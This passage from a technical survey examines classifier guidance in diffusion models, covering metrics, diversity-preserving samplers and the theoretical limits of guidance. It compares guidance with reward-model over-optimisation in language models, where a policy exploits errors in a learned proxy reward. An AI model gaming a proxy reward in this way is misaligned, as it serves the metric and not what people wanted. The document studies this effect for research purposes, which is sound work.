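Scoring pictures with a held-out classifier, one that played no part in sampling, helps guard against quirks of the guiding classifier, as in the comparison by Dinh and colleagues. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) scored the same pictures with several such classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, each of three classifiers assigned the intended class to between 96.5% and 97.2% of the pictures. On four ImageNet classes, the range was 71.8% to 75.8%.

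However, their sampler doesn't follow a classifier's gradient, so there was little reason to expect a large disagreement. They didn't repeat the test on pictures from classifier guidance, where a disagreement would have been more informative. A held-out classifier also gives higher scores to easy pictures, and the spaniel in the distance is hard for it to classify too.

FID can also be computed with features from DINOv2, an image network trained without class labels, so its features are less tied to classification than Inception's. Li and colleagues computed the distance with both networks for ordinary sampling and five methods meant to increase diversity, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. All six ranked in the same order with either network, although some of the differences were small. The best method lowered FID by 7% with Inception features and by 2% with DINOv2 features. This suggests that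 the ranking doesn't depend on Inception's features, but every method in the comparison used classifier-free guidance, so the comparison doesn't test whether classifier gradients exploit Inception.

People can notice a malformed head that a classifier ignores, but they can't notice a loss of variety when they compare two pictures at a time. In the survey by Kawar and colleagues, for example, raters more often preferred the robust classifier's pictures, which had higher precision (0.82 against 0.78) but lower recall (0.56 against 0.59). Only 30% of the pairs had at least 80% agreement among raters who chose a side. The survey compared two guided samplers, so it doesn't show whether people prefer guided pictures to unguided ones.

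Researchers increasingly replace human raters with networks that predict human preferences. ImageReward was trained on people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt, and an aesthetic score predicts how attractive people would find a picture. Li and colleagues report both for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Their table includes interval guidance, which applies guidance at only some noise levels, and their own method, DivIn, which chooses starting noise where guidance is weaker.

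| Method | Vendi Score | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 1.80 | 5.73 | 0.544 |
| DivIn | 1.86 | 5.74 | 0.534 |
| Interval guidance | 1.96 | 5.78 | 0.521 |
| Both | 1.97 | 5.79 | 0.501 |

As variety increases, the aesthetic score rises and ImageReward falls. Someone tuning the sampler with ImageReward would therefore keep ordinary guidance, but with the aesthetic score they would choose the most varied setting.

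The fall in ImageReward may mean that it gives higher scores to strongly guided images, but these methods change more than the strength of guidance. A better test would vary only the guidance scale and compare each automatic score with people's choices at every value. People would need to judge whole sets of images as well as single ones.

### Keeping more of the variety

If the base model is exact and the sampler reaches the tilted distribution, the trade-off between fidelity and diversity is unavoidable, because the tilted distribution is already the optimum. Real base models have errors and real samplers miss the tilted distribution, so there is room to improve both.

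Improving the base model can raise both precision and recall. Dhariwal and Nichol generated small images and used a second diffusion model to enlarge them to 512 pixels. Without guidance, this raised precision from 0.73 to 0.75 and recall from 0.60 to 0.64 compared with generating large images directly, and lowered FID from 23.2 to 10.0. A better classifier can help too. At $s = 4$, guidance with the robust classifier of Kawar and colleagues gave slightly higher precision and recall than guidance with the ordinary one.

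**Interval guidance**, proposed by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues in 2024, switches guidance off when the picture is almost all noise and again near the end of sampling. Early guidance pushes samples of a class towards similar layouts before their differences have formed, and late guidance changes little because the picture is mostly settled. In the ImageNet comparison by Li and colleagues, which used five runs of 10,000 pictures each, interval guidance raised recall from 0.503 to 0.564 and improved FID from 16.7 to 15.5. Precision fell from 0.833 to 0.826, which is within the variation between runs. Much of the lost variety therefore seems to come from guidance at noise levels where it does little for fidelity.

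**Guidance by a weaker model**, or autoguidance, changes what the sampler moves away from. Karras and colleagues proposed it in 2024. In place of the unconditional model, it uses a smaller or less trained version of the conditional model with the same label. The target becomes

$$p_{\text{good}}(x \mid y)^{1+w}\,/\,p_{\text{weak}}(x \mid y)^{w},$$

up to normalisation. The ratio of the two models no longer measures how easy a picture is to classify. It is high where the better model has corrected an error of the weaker one.

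A made-up example shows when this works. Suppose the real class is a normal distribution with variance 1, the better model has learned a variance of 1.2, and the weaker one has learned 1.5. At $w = 1$ the target's inverse variance is $2/1.2 - 1/1.5 = 1$, so guidance restores the real variance exactly. At $w = 2$ the variance drops to 0.86, and variety is lost again. If the weaker model had learned a variance of 0.9 instead, guidance at $w = 1$ would raise the variance to 1.8. The method relies on the weaker model making the same kind of error as the better one, only larger.

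Wang and colleagues **steer samples without classifier gradients**. At high noise, they describe each class by its average picture and main directions of variation. From these they compute a rough clean picture for the class, $D_y$, and another for the whole data set, $D_{\text{all}}$, and add a multiple of $D_y - D_{\text{all}}$ to the sampler's own estimate. At lower noise, they add a fixed vector to the activations inside the diffusion network. They find this vector in advance by fitting a model that distinguishes activations of the wanted class from those of other pictures.

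On CIFAR-10 they compared the method with classifier guidance and with TFG, which follows the gradients of a classifier trained on clean pictures.

| Method | Accuracy | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFG | 77.1% | 73.9 | 0.362 |
| Classifier guidance | 86.0% | 41.9 | 0.430 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 96.6% | 41.4 | 0.442 |

Accuracy and recall rise together down the table, so the trade-off between them differs across methods. The gain in accuracy over classifier guidance is large, but the gain in recall is only 0.012, with no reported uncertainty. The table also has just one setting of classifier guidance and no unguided model, so it doesn't show how much recall either method lost.

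The trade-off persists within a single method. When Wang and colleagues used only the high-noise correction and increased its strength from 3 to 8, accuracy rose from 62% to 80%, but FID worsened from 99 to 120.

**Diverse starting noise** is the idea behind DivIn. For each starting noise, Li and colleagues compare the clean picture the model predicts with the label and the one it predicts without it:

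$$U(x_T) = \big\|\hat x_0(x_T, y) - \hat x_0(x_T)\big\|.$$

With exact scores, this is a constant times the length of the classifier's gradient, so a high $U$ means a strong initial push. They argue that strong pushes squeeze many starting points into the same few outcomes. DivIn therefore favours noise with low $U$, by taking a Langevin step before sampling begins:

$$x_T \leftarrow x_T - \eta\big(\tau\,\nabla U(x_T) + x_T\big) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi.$$

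Here $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise, $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ sets how strongly the method avoids high $U$. At $\eta = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0$, the step multiplies the old noise by 0.95 and adds new noise of variance 0.1, which keeps the total variance almost at 1. The sampler therefore still starts from the kind of noise it was trained on. One step adds about 3% to the time per picture.

In a two-dimensional test with nine clusters, samples reached five clusters with ordinary starting noise and all nine with DivIn. On ImageNet, DivIn raised recall from 0.503 to 0.569 and lowered precision from 0.833 to 0.825. Setting $\tau$ to 0 returned recall to 0.500, close to its original value, so the gain comes from avoiding high $U$, not from the extra noise. Increasing $\tau$ to 1 raised recall to 0.607 but lowered precision to 0.807.

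Li and colleagues also found that prompts with higher $U$ gave less varied pictures, with a rank correlation of −0.4 over 1,000 prompts. This is weaker support for their explanation, because a very specific prompt could both raise $U$ and reduce variety. Their main comparison also includes ordinary guidance at only one scale, and a slightly lower scale might have gained some of the same recall.

The DivIn paper presents its method as a separate source of diversity that adds to methods acting later in the run. The evidence for this is stronger for some combinations than for others. Adding DivIn to interval guidance raised recall only from 0.564 to 0.576, less than the variation between runs, and made FID slightly worse. Both methods reduce the early influence of guidance, so their effects may largely overlap.

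Recall also needs checking against other measures. Like DivIn, the earlier method SAIL searches for starting noise where guidance is weak, but it lacks DivIn's random term, which can let the noise shrink below its normal size. At its strictest setting in the comparison, SAIL reached a recall of 0.626, higher than DivIn at any setting, but its FID jumped to 27.1 and its images were full of visible noise.

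## Over-optimisation of learned rewards compared with guidance

SAIL's high recall on noisy pictures is a case of over-optimisation, in which a proxy keeps improving after what people wanted has started to get worse. Researchers have measured over-optimisation carefully in language models, where the proxy is usually a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between two outputs to predict which they would prefer. A guiding classifier is also a learned network whose output the sampler tries to raise, so some results about rewards apply exactly to guidance, while others apply only by analogy.

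### Guiding with a reward

Jiao and colleagues extend guidance from class probabilities to any positive reward $r(x)$. Let $\lambda$ again stand for $\bar\alpha_t$, and let $r_\lambda(x)$ be the average reward of the clean pictures that could have produced the noised picture $x$. Their sampler adds $s\,\nabla\log r_\lambda(x)$ to the base model's score (they write $w$ for $s$). With exact scores and $s = 1$, it samples from the base distribution multiplied by $r$ and renormalised.

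The proof for the average reciprocal carries over with one sign changed. Under unguided sampling $r_\lambda$ is a martingale, and guidance moves the picture in the direction in which it rises fastest. The average reward therefore goes up:

$$\mathbb E\big[r_{\lambda_1}(x^s_{\lambda_1})\big] - \mathbb E\big[r_{\lambda_1}(x^0_{\lambda_1})\big] = \int_0^{\lambda_1} \frac{s}{\lambda}\;\mathbb E\Big[r_\lambda(x^s_\lambda)\,\big\|\nabla\log r_\lambda(x^s_\lambda)\big\|^2\Big]\,d\lambda.$$

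If the base model is unconditional and the reward is the class probability, this sampler is ordinary classifier guidance. The formula then shows that guided samples have a higher mean class probability than unconditional samples, which the theorem on the reciprocal does not guarantee. But this is a low baseline, since perhaps one in a thousand unconditional samples belongs to the class. The formula doesn't show that a scale of 10 gives a higher mean than a scale of 1.

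Many rewards can be negative, so Jiao and colleagues use $r(x) = e^{\beta R(x)}$, where $R$ is the original reward and $\beta$ is a positive constant. At $s = 1$, the target is the KL-penalised optimum for $R$. In *A Stochastic Analysis Approach to Conditional Diffusion Guidance*, Tang and Xu (2024) call sampling from such a target soft conditioning. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which $R$ is constant on pictures that meet the condition and minus infinity on all others.

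The theorem applies to an exponential of the reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the average reward rises. Suppose two samples each have a reward of 0, and guidance changes the rewards to 2 and −3. With $\beta = 1$, the average of $e^R$ rises from 1 to 3.7, while the average reward falls from 0 to −0.5. The best samples dominate the average of $e^R$, while the worst dominate the average of its reciprocal.

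Jiao and colleagues ran a one-dimensional test with data from an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −1 and 1, and the reward $-(x-2)^2$. They used exact scores, 4,000 steps and 100,000 samples for each scale $s$. At small scales, the samples followed the data. From about $s = 1$, they gathered around 2, and their distribution no longer resembled the data.

Even exact sampling from the target would produce much of this departure. For example, if each normal distribution has a variance of 0.25, the exact target at $s = 1$ has only 0.5% of samples in the left-hand one, and the centre of the right-hand one moves from 1 to 1.33. The departure isn't over-optimisation, because the reward in this test is the objective by definition. A sample at 2 would be a failure only if the reward were a proxy for something else, such as resemblance to the data.

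To run the sampler on pictures, one trains a second network with each training picture's loss weighted by its reward. The reward model therefore only has to score real pictures, and the sampler never searches for strange pictures that the reward model overrates. Errors on real pictures still matter, because with $\beta = 1$, a training picture whose reward is too high by 2 counts about seven times as much as it should.

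### Fine-tuning image models on a reward

A more common approach changes the diffusion model itself. DDPO (Black and colleagues, 2023) and a method by Fan and colleagues (2023) use reinforcement learning to adjust the model so that sampling runs with high rewards become more likely. DRaFT (Clark and colleagues, 2023) instead passes the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps to the diffusion model's weights. This is closer to guidance because it uses the gradient of a learned network with respect to the picture, but it changes the weights permanently.

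Such training often includes a penalty, for instance on the KL divergence from the original model. Jiao and colleagues point out that in the reinforcement-learning version, each update needs full sampling runs, and changing the strength of the penalty usually means training again. They also warn that a model that moves too far from the original over-optimises the reward and produces worse pictures. Their experiments with rewards use synthetic data and exact calculations, so they don't show how pictures get worse with a learned reward.

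### Proxy and gold rewards in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough responses would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its output the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. They then used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold reward.

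They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It leaves the language model unchanged, and its KL divergence from ordinary sampling follows from $n$ alone:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The alternative was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

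$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. In the first formula, the gold reward peaks where the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero, at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Its value there is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, half of what the initial slope would predict at that distance. At twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large, the gain has fallen back to zero.

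For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain disappears at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance. (This formula fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.)

For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward under best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 responses per prompt. At 60,000 responses, the gold reward has fallen only from 1.25 to 1.16. Losing the entire gain would take about 200 billion responses, so in this example best-of-$n$ wastes a lot of computation long before it does serious harm.

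Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for values up to 60,000. They had less success finding a formula for the proxy reward.

The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

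### Why the gold reward falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise. Among responses with a given proxy reward, the expected gold reward then rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in the proxy, namely

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

This fraction is always positive, so the gold reward would grow too slowly but never decline. Tilting with a learned classifier selects for errors in the same way when those errors are independent of the true class probability.

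Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and the optimised model then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. On this explanation, $\beta$ is smaller for larger proxies because they score unfamiliar outputs more accurately.

The gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. It comes from the same family of networks as the models trained on its labels, and the experiment treats any mistake it makes as correct. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is this gap between the labels and what people actually want.

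### What later studies confirmed and changed

The decline also occurs with direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preference between responses in place of the gold reward. Its error is half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fits about equally well, so the data do not favour the logarithmic form.

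This resembles the step from classifier guidance to classifier-free guidance. Removing the separate network leaves the trade-off in place, because the preferences or labels still shape the remaining model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $M$ comparisons, and with a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain is at most

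$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt.

The limit from $K$ holds because raising the average of a normal quantity by $m$ requires a KL divergence of at least $m^2/2\sigma^2$. The limit from $M$ holds because the comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and carry no information about the rest, so the best possible policy picks the best of roughly $2pM$ responses. The best of $k$ normal draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$.

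The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, practically the same as a curve in $\log M$ (99.0%) and more than one in $\sqrt M$ (80.3%). The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

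More data therefore helps only a little, since increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow in proportion to the logarithm of the data, and warn that a larger divergence risks over-optimisation.

Their theory supports only part of this advice. In the construction that attains the limit, the proxy is the expected true reward given the data. The policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, so the gain in true reward levels off and never falls. The true reward can decline only if the proxy is confidently wrong about some outputs.

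*Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies methods that, like best-of-$n$, select among responses at inference time. It argues that a proxy's average error is not enough to predict the harm from over-optimisation, because selection favours the few responses with the highest proxy rewards. It therefore describes, for each prompt, how densely responses cluster near the maximum reward before selection. Two proxies with the same average error can produce very different results under the same amount of selection.

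### When a KL penalty protects the true objective

Training against a reward model usually includes a KL penalty to limit the damage from the proxy's errors. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. At a given KL divergence, runs with a stronger penalty had no higher gold reward than runs with a weaker one. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

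Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when the penalty can help in principle. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ the error. Whether the penalty can help depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. This probability falls at least exponentially if the error is light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, but more slowly if it is heavy-tailed, which makes extreme errors much more common.

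Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error $X$ and the true utility $V$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's expected $V$ grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Some of the optimisation goes into selecting errors, but enough goes into raising $V$ for its expected value to keep growing.

When the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, another policy can have a very large average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base. Suppose the probability that a base output has a proxy reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$. Suppose also that a new policy raises this probability to $10/t$ for one large value of $t$, while keeping the relative probabilities of outputs the same within the group above $t$ and within the group below it. The outputs above $t$ have an average reward of $1.5t$, so the overall average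 rises by about 15 however large $t$ is.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above it | Rise in average proxy reward | KL | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

For a normal reward with the same variance, a rise of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 150. Here the required divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. A light-tailed true utility can hardly change when the KL divergence is that small, so the policy has a high proxy reward and is no more useful than before. The penalised problem also has no best solution, because the normalising constant of the tilted distribution is infinite.

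Training may not find such policies even where they exist. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found that the rewards looked light-tailed, except in one ambiguous case on random text. They then searched for a text with an extreme reward. A policy that gave the highest-reward text from this search in 1% of its responses would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.

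Light tails alone don't guarantee a good outcome, because errors may depend on the true utility. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true utility $V$ is standard normal, and the error $X$ has a variance of 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. A high proxy reward then nearly always comes from a large error on a mediocre output. As the required proxy reward grows, the expected utility tends to 1, not to 0 as they state, because among mediocre outputs those with $V$ near 1 reach a high threshold most easily. With either value, the expected utility stops rising, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were the same size but independent of $V$.

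Kwa and colleagues think this sort of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw a decline even though reward models appear light-tailed. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when utility and error are both light-tailed. That is hard to reconcile with the example above unless the two papers use different conditions or define the effect differently. They agree that heavy-tailed errors can lead to over-optimisation, and Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case of this.

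Changing the penalty can help with heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence. At order 2 it is

$$\mathcal D_2(q\,\|\,p) = \log \mathbb E_q\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $q/p$, so it hardly registers a huge ratio on a tiny share of outputs. The Rényi divergence averages the ratio itself. In the table it rises from 11.5 to 18.4 while the KL divergence nearly vanishes. If the squared reward has a finite average under the base model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average reward:

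$$\mathbb E_q[U] \le \sqrt{\mathbb E_p[U^2]}\; e^{\mathcal D_2(q\|p)/2}.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for a family of light and heavy tails. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than KL penalties did.

They also show that best-of-$n$ keeps rewards under control even with heavy tails, because it can make an output at most $n$ times as common as before. The policy in the last row of the table makes outputs above the threshold ten trillion times as common.

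### A class probability has a ceiling

The tilted distribution for guidance is exactly the one that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty when the reward is the log of the classifier's output. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, this reward cannot exceed 0. The heavy-tailed failure therefore cannot occur in the tilted distribution, even if the classifier's errors are very large.

The ceiling also gives a limit much like the one for best-of-$n$. Since $p_\phi(y \mid x)^s \le 1$,

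$$\frac{p_s(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{p_\phi(y \mid x)^s}{Z_s} \le \frac{1}{Z_s}.$$

One can sample exactly from the tilted distribution by generating unguided pictures and keeping each with probability $p_\phi(y \mid x)^s$. This takes $1/Z_s$ pictures on average for each one kept. In the earlier example with odd textures, $1/Z_{10}$ is about 142, and the odd pictures became 142 times as common, rising from 0.1% to 14%.

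For a good conditional model, the limit can be much lower. If one in ten unguided pictures gets a classifier probability of at least 0.99, then $Z_{10} \ge 0.1 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.09$, so no kind of picture can become more than about 11 times as common at $s = 10$. A flaw that appears in one in 10,000 unguided pictures would appear in at most about 11 in 10,000 pictures from the tilted distribution. If a real guided sampler shows the flaw far more often, most of the excess must come from the sampler's failure to reach that distribution.

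Classifier-free guidance lacks this protection because the class probability implied by its two learned scores can exceed 1, as Pfrommer and colleagues showed with their model. The outputs of reward models for language usually have no upper limit either, so classifier-free guidance resembles them more than classifier guidance does in this respect.

### Curves with the same shape

A ceiling limits over-optimisation but doesn't prevent it. Suppose half of the base pictures are ambiguous, with a class probability of 0.3, and nearly all the rest are clear, with a class probability of 0.9. The classifier is right about both. One picture in a thousand has a flaw that the classifier scores at 1, although its true class probability is 0.2. The exact tilted distributions then have these averages:

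| Scale $s$ | KL | Classifier's average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.901 | 0.896 |
| 40 | 1.07 | 0.912 | 0.816 |
| 60 | 3.28 | 0.953 | 0.531 |
| 100 | 6.76 | 0.999 | 0.209 |

The true average rises, peaks and falls while the classifier's average keeps rising, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. In both cases the cause is an error concentrated where the true value is low. But the curve of the true average has a different form from theirs, and its peak depends entirely on how common the flaw is and how strongly the classifier overrates it. The theory of guidance does not give their formulas, $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ and $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, so applying them to guidance would be an analogy.

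A worsening FID at high guidance scales is not evidence that guidance exploits its classifier. FID is best at an intermediate scale, just as gold reward peaks at an intermediate amount of optimisation, but the causes can be quite different. Even with a perfect classifier, FID gets worse at high scales because the pictures lose variety. With a perfect reward model, gold reward would not fall under best-of-$n$, because there would be no gap between it and the proxy.

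Gold rewards measure one response at a time, so they reveal little about variety. A language model that always gave the same excellent answer to a prompt would lose no reward. Optimisation narrows the tilted distribution for both rewards and class probabilities, but the gold-reward curves can't show how much variety the language models lost.

Gao and colleagues average over prompts and responses, and Li and Jiao average over pictures, so in both cases the average can improve while some outputs get worse. If the reward is exact, the response that best-of-$n$ keeps is never worse than the first of the $n$ it generated. Guidance lacks this guarantee. Even with an exact class probability, a guided run can produce a worse picture where an unguided run with the same random numbers produced a good one.

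### Where guidance works differently

Like best-of-$n$, guidance doesn't change the model's weights. Each picture starts from the same base model, so a user who finds the pictures overdone can lower the guidance scale for the next one. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous ones, so undoing over-optimisation means returning to an earlier copy of the model. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

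The reward models in those experiments also score only finished responses, whereas guidance acts at every noise level. Guidance can therefore push a sample in the wrong direction early in sampling, an error that has no equivalent in best-of-$n$.

The guided sampler also does not sample from the tilted distribution, even with exact scores. For rewards, Aouad and colleagues came much closer to the tilted distribution by generating 8,192 responses per prompt and weighting each by the exponential of its proxy reward. Their results for this distribution nearly matched those for best-of-$n$.

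Gao and colleagues warn against using the KL divergence to compare different methods, since reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-$n$ for the same change in reward. Guidance scales are even harder to compare, because the same $s$ has different effects in different systems. The KL divergence would still be a better axis than $s$ for studying a single guided sampler, and for the random sampler it is easy to bound. A guided step shifts the mean by $s\Sigma g$, so the divergence of that step from the unguided one is $\tfrac12 s^2 g^\top\Sigma g$. Adding these terms over a run and averaging over many guided runs gives

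$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{guided pictures}\,\|\,\text{unguided pictures}) \;\le\; \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \tfrac12\, s^2\, g_t^\top \Sigma_t\, g_t\Big].$$

The same kind of sum can be taken over the words of a language model's response. It is an equality in that case because every choice the model made can be read from the finished text, whereas the noisy pictures that led to a finished picture can't be recovered from it. An experimenter could plot human judgements of the pictures against this quantity to get the curve for guidance that Gao and colleagues drew for rewards.
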